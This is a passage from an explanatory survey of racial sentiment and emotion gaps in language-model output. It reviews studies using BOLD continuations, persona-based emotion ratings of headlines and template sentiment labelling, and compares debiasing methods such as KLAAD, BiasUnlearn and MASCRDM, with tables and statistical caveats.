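The ranking of the three models is uncertain, because each group's average comes from only about 50 continuations and the confidence intervals for the three racial gaps overlap. Small samples also tend to inflate an average of absolute differences, which may be one reason these gaps are larger than Qwen's.

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* covers more models, five base models and six further trained to follow instructions, with ten continuations per prompt from each. On one of its automatic measures, scores for Asian Americans were 0.02 to 0.07 higher than those for European Americans, depending on the model, while scores for African Americans ranged from 0.03 lower to 0.03 higher. Scores for Hispanic and Latino Americans were 0.02 to 0.10 lower than those for European Americans in all eleven models, but the difference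 was statistically significant in only two.

That is the reverse of the Qwen result, where Hispanic and Latino Americans scored 0.04 higher than European Americans. Their position is the least certain of the four groups, probably because there are only 103 prompts about them. Drawing ten continuations from each prompt gives 1,030 texts, but they are still about the same few people.

*From Minds to Models*, which put explicit racial labels into prompts for older GPT models, also found a fairly low average for Latino prompts (0.39), compared with 0.45 for African American, 0.54 for Asian and 0.60 for European prompts. The average pairwise gap is 0.12, close to Llama's on BOLD, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers found a small overall effect of race, which disappeared when they repeated the test on ranks instead of raw scores, and no pair of groups differed significantly after correction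 for multiple comparisons.

The study also included two labels that often refer to the same people. "Indigenous American" averaged 0.51 and "Native American" 0.48. The 0.03 difference between the labels is as large as the one between African and European Americans in the Qwen results.

None of these models is among the most capable available in late 2026. Tone changes a good deal with a model's size and training, so the newest models may not have the same gaps.

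### Why the order of the groups differs

Here is how three of the studies rank the groups, from the most favourable result to the least.

| Study | Measure | Order |
|---|---|---|
| *BOLD* | Share of negative texts | Asian, Hispanic and Latino, European, African American |
| *MASCRDM* | Average sentiment | Asian, Hispanic and Latino, African American, European |
| *From Minds to Models* | Average sentiment | European, Asian, African American, Latino |

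Between the 2021 results and the Qwen results, only African and European Americans changed places. The two studies measured different things, so this change does not by itself show progress or overcorrection by newer models.

The share of negative texts doesn't measure how many texts are positive, and this matters for *BOLD*'s valence figures. Across the six sources, texts about African Americans were the most often clearly unpleasant (3.4%) but also the most often clearly pleasant (35.3%). For texts about European Americans, the shares were 2.7% and 32.2%. African Americans might therefore have ranked above European Americans in 2021 as well if the paper had reported averages.

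The direction of the gap also depends on the model, as it already did in 2021. GPT-2 wrote unpleasant texts slightly more often about European Americans (3.4%, compared with 3.0% for African Americans), while CTRL with the thoughts code did so more often about African Americans (5.0%, compared with 3.5%). Pooling the sources hides this difference.

Later training can also change the order. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* found that instruction-tuned models judged marginalised groups more favourably when a short description stated a person's race, gender or other traits. The researchers suspect that the explicit mention triggers socially desirable behaviour learned after initial training. BOLD's openings seldom state anyone's race, so the effect may be weaker there, but it could still raise sentiment more for some groups than others when the model recognises a name.

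Finally, studies that use BOLD don't necessarily use the same people. With about 50 continuations per group, *The Illusion of Debiasing* could have covered at most about 1% of the 4,839 European American prompts, but almost half of the Hispanic and Latino ones. Another sample of 50 European Americans might include more generals and fewer comedians. *From Minds to Models* had no fixed list of people, because its prompts asked the model to name someone.

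### Whether different lives explain the gaps

BOLD's racial groups may contain different mixes of careers, which could produce a gap even if race itself has no effect on the model's text. Dhamala and colleagues used only actors and actresses for their gender prompts, so that differences in profession would not look like differences between men and women, but they did not restrict the race prompts to one profession.

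The Qwen results give a rough idea of how much occupation could matter. Sentences about actors averaged +0.30 and sentences about actresses +0.32, both higher than the average for any racial group. Sentences about scientific occupations averaged +0.12, and those about corporate titles +0.33. If one group's list contained 20 percentage points more actors than another's, and correspondingly fewer scientists, its average would be about 0.036 higher at these scores. That is more than the 0.03 difference between African and European Americans, so a modest difference in careers could produce a gap of the size that these studies report. The comparison is loose, because the profession prompts describe occupations in general and the actor prompts describe individuals.

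Wikipedia's original sentences are a better baseline. They are about the same people and begin with the same words as the models' texts, so they also reflect any differences in those people's lives and careers. If the gap in a model's text is no larger than the gap in the original sentences, the model has not added to it. The next table shows the percentage of texts that *BOLD* classified as containing each emotion. The model rows are averages of the five settings.

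| Emotion | Source | African American | European American | Hispanic and Latino American | Asian American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Wikipedia | 5.12 | 4.71 | 3.88 | 2.67 |
| Anger | Models | 7.14 | 6.61 | 4.08 | 4.06 |
| Sadness | Wikipedia | 5.12 | 5.60 | 3.88 | 2.44 |
| Sadness | Models | 7.39 | 7.79 | 4.86 | 4.44 |
| Fear | Wikipedia | 6.69 | 7.09 | 4.85 | 4.30 |
| Fear | Models | 9.02 | 9.35 | 5.24 | 6.22 |
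| Disgust | Wikipedia | 2.80 | 2.25 | 2.91 | 0.70 |
| Disgust | Models | 3.74 | 3.12 | 2.72 | 1.97 |

These results largely support the objection. The models wrote more emotional text than Wikipedia about nearly everyone, but mostly kept the groups in the same order. The gap in anger between African and European Americans was 0.41 points in Wikipedia and 0.53 in the models' text, and the gap in disgust was 0.55 and 0.62. Sadness and fear were more common for European Americans in both. The gap in anger between African and Asian Americans was larger, and grew from 2.45 points in Wikipedia to 3.08 in the models' text, so about four fifths of it was already in Wikipedia.

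Joy and arousal are not useful for comparing the groups, because most texts were classified the same way on each. In every group, about 95% of texts were classified as joyful and more than 80% as low in arousal.

However, CTRL's results with its two Reddit codes were an important exception to the average of the five settings. The difference in anger between African and European Americans widened to 1.05 points, more than twice Wikipedia's, and the difference in disgust rose to 0.99 points with the opinions code and 1.40 with the thoughts code. BERT and GPT-2 had smaller differences than Wikipedia on both emotions. So differences in people's lives can account for most of the gap between these two groups in some models, but not in a model imitating Reddit.

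The test also somewhat favors the models, because the scored text includes the opening. The opening is identical in the Wikipedia sentence and the continuation, so it makes the two more alike whatever the model writes. The effect must be strongest for BERT, because Dhamala and colleagues limited its texts to 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the openings are six to nine words long.

A model can add negative claims about a person that appear nowhere in the prompt and need not reflect anything the person did. BERT continued a gender prompt ending "is an American actor and" by calling the person a serial killer convicted of kidnapping, murder and robbery. For the prompt "On February 4, 2009, Debbie Allen was", the original sentence is positive but a model's continuation is negative. CTRL continued a third prompt, which gives a date in 2014 and a person's name, with an arrest for domestic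 violence and child endangerment.

Model text about Hispanic and Latino Americans can be less negative than Wikipedia's. In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, 12.6% of the Wikipedia texts about this group were negative, the highest share of any group, and the models' completions were less negative. If the study used all of BOLD's prompts for the group, 12.6% is 13 texts out of 103. The Wikipedia texts already differed by group in their other sentiment shares too, with Asian Americans having the highest positive share, at 44.3%, and European Americans the highest neutral share, at 60.4%.

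Dhamala and colleagues warn against treating Wikipedia as a fair standard, because its editors are demographically unrepresentative and its articles have biases that resemble the models'. If editors are more likely to mention an arrest when the subject is Black, a model that does the same will match the baseline. Comparing model text with Wikipedia can therefore show what a model adds and what it repeats, but not whether an article is negative because its subject had a hard life or because the editors described that life harshly.

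Asking the same question about every group avoids the problem of fixed biographies. *From Minds to Models* used 14 questions, including requests to describe a brave leader or a successful entrepreneur, and varied only the racial label. But the model then selects whose life to describe. An answer about a brave Indigenous Australian leader who resisted dispossession would probably get a lower sentiment score, even if it was admiring.

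## Gaps when models rate emotions or label sentiment

A researcher can supply the text and ask the model only to rate it with one word from a short list, such as "happy", "neutral" or "unhappy". This keeps the model from choosing whose life to describe. Every group gets the same text with a different label, so differences in careers or biographies can't explain a gap. The model's answer is the score, so no separate scoring program can distort the result.

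The drawback of having a model pick a word from a list is that it might choose "unhappy" from three options but never mention unhappiness in ordinary writing. Studies also use the race label in different ways. It may describe the character the model is playing or a person in the sentence it reads, or it may be one of the answers the model can give. The direction of the gap changes with the label's role.

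### Emotion ratings from twelve personas

In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki told four small, inexpensive models to react to headlines while pretending to be, for example, a 25-year-old Black male. The models were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano. The headlines were short claims from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact, 300 false and 300 true. The 12 personas combined three races (White, Black and Asian), two genders and two ages (25 and 60), and none had a stated personality.

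For each headline, the model chose a positive, neutral or negative word on six scales.

| Scale | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | Happy | Unhappy |
| Anger | Calm | Angry |
| Fear | Fearless | Fearful |
| Confidence | Confident | Confused |
| Control | Being protected | Being controlled |
| Mental state | Mentally sharp | Mentally exhausted |

A model's choice can depend on the order of the options, so the researchers ran every prompt six times, once for each possible order, and kept a rating only if at least four runs agreed. They also presented each headline with and without a statement of whether it was true. In total, they made about 346,000 requests.

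To compare the personas, they coded the ratings as 0 (negative), 1 (neutral) or 2 (positive) and fitted an ordinal logistic regression, a model for outcomes that have an order but no exact distances. For a rating Y and a threshold k of 0 or 1,

log[P(Y ≤ k) / P(Y > k)] = θₖ - (b₁·Black + b₂·Asian + b₃·Female + b₄·Age 60)

Each named trait equals 1 if the persona has it and 0 if not, and θₖ sets the overall level. The odds ratio for Black personas compared with White ones is e^b₁. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means more negative ratings for Black personas.

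On false headlines with no truth label, the median odds ratio was 0.64. At that ratio, if half of a White persona's ratings were neutral or better, 39% of the ratings from a Black persona of the same age and gender would be.

AlDahoul and colleagues compared ratings for Black and White personas across four models, six scales, and true and false headlines each shown with and without a label. They obtained usable estimates for 92 of the 96 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant in 84, and Black personas received the more negative ratings in 82 of those. The two exceptions were Claude's ratings on the mood and control scales when the prompt labeled a false headline as false. All 84 differences remained significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons, and 75 did after a stricter one.

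Asian personas also got more negative ratings than White ones in 60 of 67 significant comparisons. But the pattern is less uniform, because Llama rated Asian personas happier and calmer than White ones on unlabelled headlines.

Some headlines were about race, and a model might reasonably portray a Black character as more troubled by those. To check whether this explained the disparity, two of the researchers coded all 600 headlines without seeing whether they were true. They agreed that 42 concerned race, immigration or policing. On the other 558, the Black personas still had significantly more negative ratings in 80 of 92 comparisons, and the median odds ratio was almost the same as on the race-related headlines (0.59 and 0.61). The disparity was smallest for Claude (a median of 0.83 on the unrelated headlines) and largest for Nemotron (0.49).

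On these unrelated headlines, the average rating was 0.15 to 0.18 lower for Black personas, depending on the condition. That is equivalent to 15 to 18 of every 100 ratings dropping one step, from positive to neutral or from neutral to negative. This gap is not directly comparable to the 0.03 gap between the Qwen model's African American and European American sentiment averages. Both scales are two points wide (0 to 2 for the ratings, -1 to +1 for sentiment), but a model choosing among three words can only move in whole steps.

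These differences may not all be errors. If Black Americans feel less protected than White Americans when they read the news, a model playing a character might be imitating a real difference. The topic check suggests that concern about particular headlines probably isn't the main cause, but it can't rule out a general difference in how protected people feel, and the study has no ratings from people for comparison. AlDahoul and colleagues therefore propose equal ratings as a design target for products that use personas, and warn against treating the results as evidence about real groups. Some of the widest gaps were in anger, which matches an old stereotype of Black people as angry.

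The study is also limited because it used only one wording of each instruction and had no Hispanic or Latino persona. The two studies of labelling and choosing described below include that group, but neither has the model play a character.

### Telling the model whether a headline is true

Stating whether a headline was true affected tone much more than the persona's race did. The researchers first measured this effect without personas, on 1,000 false and 1,000 true headlines, by asking each model to imagine it was capable of emotions.

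When the prompt said that a false headline was false, positive ratings rose from 15% to 68% across the four models and six scales, and negative ratings fell from 57% to 13%. Claude chose "confident" for 22% of the false headlines without this label and 99.6% of those with it. GPT's and Llama's ratings also went from mostly negative to mostly positive overall, although GPT's mood ratings all became neutral. Nemotron still chose "unhappy" for about 96% of the labelled headlines. When the prompt said that a true headline was true, positive ratings rose only from 27% to 30%, and negative ratings from 41% to 44%.

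This difference is not very surprising, because many of the false claims were alarming, and learning that an alarming claim is false is a relief. The labelled prompt also asked the model to reflect on its response in light of the label, so the label alone may not explain the whole shift. Because the model saw each version in a separate request, it never revised an earlier answer.

With personas, the tone level could rise sharply while the racial gap remained or grew. The next table shows Black personas' average rating minus White personas' on the 300 false headlines, without and with the label.

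| Scale | GPT | Llama | Claude | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | -0.10 → -0.26 | -0.05 → -0.17 | -0.03 → +0.12 | -0.12 → -0.12 |
| Anger | -0.16 → -0.32 | -0.05 → -0.11 | -0.03 → -0.02 | -0.15 → -0.39 |
| Fear | -0.08 → -0.30 | -0.07 → -0.03 | -0.09 → 0.00 | -0.19 → -0.24 |
| Confidence | -0.14 → -0.59 | -0.03 → -0.05 | -0.13 → -0.01 | -0.23 → -0.32 |
| Control | -0.20 → +0.02 | -0.16 → -0.03 | -0.10 → +0.06 | -0.14 → -0.59 |
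| Mental state | -0.43 → -0.40 | -0.32 → -0.04 | -0.25 → -0.01 | -0.28 → -0.41 |

GPT's gap widened on mood, anger, fear and confidence, disappeared on control and barely changed on mental state. Nemotron's gap widened significantly on anger, control and mental state. Nearly all of Claude's gaps shrank or reversed. On true headlines, the label changed the gaps much less.

Claude and Llama may have smaller gaps with the label mainly because their ratings had little room left to differ. Claude chose "mentally sharp" for 99.4% of its labelled ratings on false headlines, whichever persona it was given. VADER's formula has a similar effect because it gives very positive texts nearly the same score, close to +1.

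Whether the gap in Llama's mental-state ratings shrank or grew depends on the measure. The difference in average ratings fell from 0.32 to 0.04, but the odds ratio moved from 0.44 to 0.23, further from equality. This can happen when ratings are near the end of a scale. If 98% of one group's ratings are positive and 95% of another's are, the groups differ by only three percentage points, but their odds of a positive rating are 49 to 1 and 19 to 1, which gives an odds ratio of 0.39. The difference in averages is a better guide to how often a user would notice anything, though the odds ratio can still detect an association between race and emotion when almost every answer is positive.

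Nemotron's results with the false label are the least reliable, because the researchers excluded about half of its answers, which changed with the order of the options. Exclusions don't seem to explain the overall racial disparity. Across all models and conditions, 49 of the 82 disparities remained even when the researchers assumed that every excluded rating for a Black persona was as positive as possible.

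### Sentences about White people labelled negative

Models can show a gap in the opposite direction when they label the sentiment of a sentence. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) inserted six racial or ethnic labels, including Hispanic, into three sets of sentence templates. One set contains opinions, such as praise for a splendid show of some group's heritage. Another contains neutral job descriptions, such as what a White, Asian or Hispanic cartoonist does. The third comes from Sheng and colleagues' work on regard.

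The researchers first trained models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families to label sentences as negative, neutral or positive. They also tested six models, including Gemma-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on the opinion templates using only prompts. All of these models are older than the four in the headline study.

They counted two kinds of mistake: labeling a positive or neutral sentence negative, and labeling a negative or neutral sentence positive. A group's gap is its error rate minus the average across all groups. If a model wrongly labeled 12% of the sentences about one group negative, and the average across groups was 7%, that group's gap would be +5 percentage points.

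On the opinion templates, most of the trained models mislabeled sentences about White people as negative more often than average, and all of them mislabeled such sentences as positive less often than average. Prompting gave a similar pattern with wider margins of error, so the extra training can't be the whole cause. Sentences about White people had the highest or lowest rate of wrong negative labels of any group in 58% of the comparisons, and the highest or lowest rate of wrong positive labels in all of them.

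An earlier version of the work, *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (Kohankhaki, Tian and colleagues, 2024), points to similar signs in free text. Continuations from the older models GPT-3 and Gopher tended to get lower sentiment scores when explicitly linked to White people.

Kohankhaki and colleagues attribute these mistakes to markedness rather than to bias against White people. Markedness is the habit of mentioning a trait only when it differs from what the reader will assume. English-language writers often say "a Black president" but rarely "a White president", because many readers will assume that a president is White. A model trained on such text will seldom have seen "a White cartoonist" in an ordinary sentence, so it makes more mistakes on a template that contains the phrase.

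The researchers did not test this explanation directly, which would probably require training a model from scratch on text that states everyone's race equally often. They do report similar irregularities for the unmarked groups in gender and sexuality, which supports the explanation. But sentences about African Americans often had the same pattern of errors, even though writers mention that group's race frequently. Markedness can't explain both results, so there must be at least one other cause, possibly ordinary prejudice in the training text.

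Some of the labels counted as mistakes may also be reasonable readings. The templates treat praise for a splendid show of heritage as positive for every group, but praise for White heritage could remind a reader of white nationalism. The job descriptions don't have this problem, and on them the excess of negative labels was close to zero except in the RoBERTa and Llama-2 models. But every model labeled the descriptions of White workers positive less often than average, which is harder to explain by political associations.

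The gaps may be getting smaller. Averaged over the three sets of templates, the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of false negative labels was 20.7 percentage points for Llama-2-13B and 2.0 for Llama-3-8B. For false positive labels, the difference was 14.3 points for Llama-2-13B and 8.9 for Llama-3-8B.

### The same models, opposite directions

The headline study and the template study used different models, so the reversal could come from the models instead of the task. In *No LLM is Free From Bias*, Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025) tested the same four small models on several tasks, which helps separate the two explanations. One of the models, TinyLlama, gave unusable answers more than 90% of the time on the first two tasks below, so only the other three models' results are informative for those tasks.

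The first task, from the UnQover test, gives the model a passage and a question that the passage doesn't answer. In an example about gender, the model reads that Gloria and Larry live in the same city and has to choose which of them was the teacher. Some questions are flattering and others unflattering, so the researchers scored each group by its share of the answers to flattering questions minus its share of the answers to unflattering ones. The second task gives the model a toxic sentence and asks for the speaker's race.

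| Group | Flattering minus unflattering answers, in points (Phi / Mistral / Llama) | Toxic sentences attributed to the group (Phi / Mistral / Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| White | +8.1 / +1.1 / +3.3 | 88% / 45% / 86% |
| Asian | -0.9 / -0.4 / +0.8 | 1% / 12% / 8% |
| Hispanic | -0.1 / -1.8 / -2.2 | 1% / 1% / 0% |
| Black | -3.7 / -3.3 / -0.3 | 5% / 7% / 2% |

All three models favour White people in the first task, but in the second, White people are most often the suspects. Hispanic people do slightly badly in the first task and rarely appear in the second. Two people testing the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions if each ran only one of the tasks.

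The toxicity result is probably not evidence of hostility towards White people. A model that assumes most writers of English are White would give the same answer for a recipe or a weather report. Kumar and colleagues used only sentences with a toxicity score of at least 0.5, so they had no harmless sentences for comparison. The same assumption may affect UnQover, where Llama named White people most often in answer to both flattering questions (29.7%) and unflattering ones (26.4%). Subtracting one share from the other removes much of that general preference.

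In a third task, the models rated the intensity of an emotion from 1 to 100 in sentences such as "Alonzo feels miserable". These sentences come from the 2018 test of sentiment systems, in which most systems gave higher anger, fear and sadness scores to African American names. The direction of the difference varied among the newer models. For anger, the average was 1.5 points higher for African American names with Phi and 1.8 points higher with Llama, but 0.7 points lower with Mistral. For sadness, Llama's average was 3.5 points lower for African American names, the largest difference in any of the three models' anger, fear or sadness ratings.

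The study also includes two tests that measure stereotyped word choice rather than tone. On StereoSet, the three models chose the stereotyped option about race in 53% to 65% of cases, where 50% would be balanced. On CrowS-Pairs, between 25% and 41% of their answers about race were unusable.

### What the wording can explain

Answers about an explicitly White person can be positive despite markedness. The headline study also stated race openly, in phrases such as "25-year-old White male", and the White personas usually received the most positive ratings. In *From Minds to Models*, the label "European" likewise had the highest average sentiment. If the unusual mention of a White person's race lowers ratings a little, the true gap between Black and White personas could be larger than AlDahoul and colleagues measured.

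The tasks also involve different judgements. The response to a persona prompt depends on which emotions the model associates with the persona's race. A sentiment label depends on how the model interprets the sentence, and a guess about the speaker's race depends partly on the model's estimate of how common each group is. The same model could associate Black people with anger, label mentions of "White heritage" as negative and guess that anonymous writers are White. Averaging the three results into a single racial bias score would hide these differences.

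Two additions would make such experiments easier to interpret. One is a no-label control like the one in *From Minds to Models*, which Kohankhaki and colleagues also suggest. This baseline is imperfect because the model may already assume that an unlabelled CEO is White. The other is to have the same models do two tasks with the same headlines: react to them in character, and label their sentiment with a person's race stated in the text. If the gap reversed again, differences between models or source texts could not explain the reversal.

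## Debiasing through training and changes inside the model

A developer who controls a model can try to close a gap by training it further or by adjusting its internal calculations while it generates text. Most of these methods target something other than sentiment, such as how readily the model accepts a stereotype, and researchers then check whether the tone of its text has changed too.

### Matching the tone after swapping one word

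Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) were an early exception, targeting sentiment directly. In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, they trained models to keep a similar tone when one identifying word in a text changes. When a passage reaches the word "accountant", for example, the training program makes a copy that ends in "baker" instead and compares the model's hidden states for the two versions. Hidden states are the lists of numbers in which a model represents the text so far. Because they determine what the model writes next, the program can compare them instead of generating and scoring thousands of continuations at every step, which takes less computation.

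Training had three stages. Huang and colleagues first trained a model on news or Wikipedia articles in the usual way. They then trained a small classifier to predict sentiment from the model's hidden states, using labels from Google's sentiment service. Finally, they continued training the model on passages that contained an identifying word, with the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce)

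L = L_LM + λ · L_fairness

L_LM measures how badly the model predicts the next word, L_fairness is the distance between the two versions, and λ is the weight given to that distance.

They tried two distances. One compares the hidden states themselves, which pushes the model to treat accountants and bakers alike in every respect. The other passes the hidden states through the sentiment classifier and compares only the results. In principle, the model can still write about tax for one and bread for the other, provided the tone is similar.

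They measured the remaining gap with the Wasserstein-1 distance between two sets of sentiment scores. This is the absolute difference between the shares of the two sets that score above a cut-off, averaged over all cut-offs from 0 to 1. It detects when one group has more very positive texts and also more very negative ones, which a difference in averages can miss. For GPT-2's continuations about accountants and bakers, the distance was 0.13.

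Both versions of the training reduced such distances, and a larger λ usually reduced them further. Human ratings also showed smaller distances. With the sentiment version, the distance fell from 0.333 to 0.056 between continuations about a designer and an accountant, and from 0.291 to 0.155 between those about Libya and Iceland. Each comparison used only 50 continuations per prompt.

The models also became less likely to write about the subject of the prompt. Before debiasing, 9.9% of the news model's continuations of occupation prompts mentioned the occupation. This fell to between 5.6% and 1.8% when training compared hidden states directly, and to between 6.4% and 2.4% when it compared sentiment. The models' general ability to predict text hardly changed, so the usual quality check would not have revealed the problem. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a model would have no gap if it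 ignored the identifying word completely.

The study covered 10 countries, 29 occupations, and 17 male and 17 female first names. It mentions ethnicity only as a possible extension, so it shows that this kind of training can reduce sentiment gaps, but not that it reduces racial ones.

### Four methods with other targets

*MASCRDM* compares four newer methods on Qwen3-8B and reports sentiment scores for the racial groups in BOLD. None of the four trains the model to write about different groups in the same tone.

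| Method | What it changes | What it aims for |
|---|---|---|
| KLAAD | Weights, through extra training | Similar attention to a stereotype and its opposite |
| Fairness Mediator | Activations, while the model runs | Equal chances of naming each group after a negative idea |
| BiasUnlearn | Weights, through extra training | No preference for stereotypes over their opposites |
| MASCRDM | Data, weights and updates, during training | Lower probability for unfavourable claims about any group |

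KLAAD works on attention, the part of a model that sets how heavily each earlier word counts when it processes the next one. Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *KLAAD*, took sets of three sentences from StereoSet. In one set, a male is considered "dominant" (the stereotype), "sensitive" (its opposite) or "donuts" (nonsense). The training loss is a weighted sum:

L = λ₁ · L_CE + λ₂ · L_KL + λ₃ · L_triplet

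The first term keeps the model able to predict both meaningful sentences. The second penalises differences between the final layer's attention patterns for those two sentences. The third pulls their hidden states together until they are closer, by a set margin, than those of the stereotype and the nonsense sentence.

Kim and colleagues sought to show that attention carries bias by comparing sentence pairs from CrowS-Pairs, such as a sentence about a mother disowning her daughter for being lesbian and the same sentence with "straight" instead. The largest difference in attention involved the group word in 48% of pairs, compared with 9% expected by chance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the group word is usually what differs between the two sentences, so attention would probably differ most there even in an unbiased model. Haque, Fu and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning LLMs with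 Cross-Attention-based Weight Decay for Bias Mitigation*, also attribute bias to attention placing too much emphasis on words such as "he" and "she", and their method changes the model's architecture to counter this.

*Fairness Mediator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changes a model's activations, the numbers it calculates for a particular text, without changing its weights. The researchers first asked ChatGPT for stereotypes about each group and for sentences linking each stereotype to the group. They cut each sentence off before the group's name, leaving openings such as "The violence was carried out by a". For about 1,000 openings per type of bias, they recorded the model's activations and the probability it gave each group's name as the next word. Then they trained a small network, the prober, to predict those probabilities from the activations.

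When the model is in use, Fairness Mediator picks the layers where the prober predicts best. It adjusts their activations, in up to 20 small steps, until the prober predicts nearly equal probabilities for all groups. A limit on the total change is meant to protect the rest of the text. Fairness Mediator starts with violence and equalises the probabilities of the groups that might follow, whereas BOLD starts with a person and scores the words that follow. A model could therefore meet Fairness Mediator's target and still write more negatively about one group.

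BiasUnlearn, the method in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025), sorts StereoSet into stereotypes, counter-stereotypes and unrelated sentences. Training lowers the probability of the stereotypes relative to a reference copy of the model, raises the probability of the counter-stereotypes, and keeps predictions on the unrelated sentences close to the copy's. These three objectives are weighted 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Two safeguards are meant to stop the model from acquiring the opposite prejudice. The method mixes a few counter-stereotypes into the set to be forgotten, and it swaps the roles of the two sets for any category in which the model starts to choose counter-stereotypes more often. In the original version, training stops once the model chooses stereotypes between 48% and 52% of the time in every category.

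An earlier approach, in *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (2024), was to work out how training on biased text changes a model's weights and then subtract that change. This lowered LLaMA-2 7B's bias score by 11.8%.

MASCRDM intervenes during ordinary training. Its developers and legal experts turned 13 laws, standards and codes, including the European Union's data protection regulation and Chinese rules on generative AI, into checks for each stage of training. A language model with extra training in compliance checks every batch of examples before the main model learns from it. It can rewrite a biased answer or reduce the example's weight from 1 to 0.30.

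The system also tests the model at every step with 36 sets of three sentences, covering nine kinds of bias. The sentences in each set make the same unfavourable claim about a stereotyped group, a contrasting group and nobody in particular. If naming a group changes the model's internal activity too much, the system corrects the model's attention, adjusts the numbers that represent the group words, or shrinks the updates to the neurons involved.

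Finally, MASCRDM adds a penalty to the training loss. Let NLL be the average improbability of the words in a sentence (their negative log-likelihood), so that a higher value means a less likely sentence. The penalty for one set is

max(0, 0.5 + NLL_N - NLL_S) + max(0, 0.5 + NLL_N - NLL_C)

and it enters the loss with a weight of 0.10. Here is an invented example. If the values are 3.0 for N, 2.8 for S and 3.3 for C, the penalty is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. It disappears once S and C both reach 3.5. But it also disappears if S is 3.5 and C is 5.0, when the model still finds the claim much more likely about the stereotyped group. The penalty discourages unfavourable claims about every group without requiring equal treatment.

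### The racial gaps after debiasing

These are the average sentiment scores in *MASCRDM*. The first row is the undebiased Qwen model.

| Method | African American | European American | Hispanic and Latino American | Asian American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| KLAAD | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| BiasUnlearn | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| MASCRDM | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

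The paper does not calculate differences between groups, but they follow from the averages.

| Method | Tone level, all groups | African American minus European American | Range without Asian Americans | Range, all groups | Average pairwise gap | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | +0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.052 | |
| KLAAD | 0.53 | -0.03 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.072 | +0.020 |
| BiasUnlearn | 0.19 | +0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.058 | +0.007 |
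| MASCRDM | 0.19 | +0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.043 | -0.008 |

Because of rounding, a difference between two groups can be off by up to 0.01, and a change in that difference by up to 0.02. For the average pairwise gap of four groups, rounding can shift the change by at most about 0.013. Only KLAAD's change is larger than that. The increase for BiasUnlearn and the decrease for MASCRDM could both be due to rounding alone, and sampling error adds further uncertainty.

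KLAAD made the text much more positive about every group. Average sentiment rose by 0.37 for Hispanic and Latino Americans but by only 0.28 for African Americans, whose average went from slightly above that of European Americans to slightly below it. The African American average still more than doubled, which on its own could suggest that the model had become fairer to them.

The gap may have widened more than the scores show. The sentiment scores in Kim and colleagues' own tests come from VADER, whose formula compresses differences between high scores. If these scores also come from VADER, and each average is treated as the score of one typical text, the three-group range of 0.04 corresponds to a difference of about 0.16 in summed word ratings, and KLAAD's range of 0.10 corresponds to about 0.62. By that rough calculation, the gap in wording nearly quadrupled, while the gap in scores grew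 two and a half times.

With BiasUnlearn, the range of group averages stays at 0.10 across all four groups. If Asian Americans are excluded, it doubles from 0.04 to 0.08, because the Hispanic and Latino average rose by 0.02 and the European American average fell by 0.02. This increase is slightly too large to be explained by rounding, but it relies on the Hispanic and Latino group, which has only 103 prompts.

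MASCRDM shows the opposite pattern. Its range shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08 when Asian Americans are included and grows slightly when they are left out. The groups moved closer mainly because the text about Asian Americans, who had the highest average, became 0.03 less positive. This counts as progress if the aim is to treat people equally, but no group's average rose, so the groups that were worse off before did not benefit.

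Fairness Mediator also lowered the Asian American average to 0.23. On its own, this is not evidence of a smaller gap.

The other scores follow a similar pattern. For Asian Americans, KLAAD raised valence from 0.45 to 0.57 and arousal from -0.04 to +0.08. Joy rose from 0.23 to 0.27 and fear from 0.15 to 0.17, so the text became more emotional overall, not just more cheerful. After MASCRDM, anger and sadness were 0.14 for all four groups, while fear and disgust each differed by at most 0.01 between groups and joy by at most 0.02. Arousal was -0.07 for European Americans and -0.04 for the other three groups. These differences were about as small before debiasing, so any method had little to improve.

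### Unequal starting points

The methods did not all start from the same model, which makes it harder to tell what caused the changes. Fairness Mediator adjusts the paper's "base" model (first row), which had already been trained on general instructions mixed with StereoSet's stereotypes. MASCRDM monitors training on the same mixture. KLAAD and BiasUnlearn start from a model trained only on the general instructions, then train it on StereoSet with the counter-stereotypes included.

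A difference between KLAAD and the first row could therefore come from KLAAD's attention term, from the training sentences, or from the model having skipped the stage meant to make it biased. A Qwen model trained only on the general instructions would help separate these causes, but the comparison doesn't include one. A separate test of MASCRDM's components has another "base" row, described as the original backbone, with somewhat different results. That row may be the untouched Qwen model, but it has no sentiment scores.

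KLAAD's effect on Qwen is more puzzling because Kim and colleagues found in their own tests that it made text less positive. On BOLD's gender prompts, Llama-3.2-3B's average sentiment fell from 0.28 to 0.17 for men and from 0.35 to 0.23 for women. In *MASCRDM*, the corresponding averages for the Qwen model rose from 0.30 to 0.72 and from 0.32 to 0.73.

The two experiments used different models, and only the Qwen model had instruction training first. The Qwen experiment also used only one of StereoSet's two parts, in which a second sentence comments on a person introduced in the first. Many of these comments are short judgements, such as "He is smart in science." The Qwen model trained with KLAAD continued a prompt about John Wayne in a similar style, calling him "a man of honor" and an expert marksman. The model may have learned to write short praise, but this is a guess, since Kim and colleagues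 used such sentences too. Either way, it isn't safe to assume that KLAAD will move a new model's tone in a particular direction.

### What the methods cost

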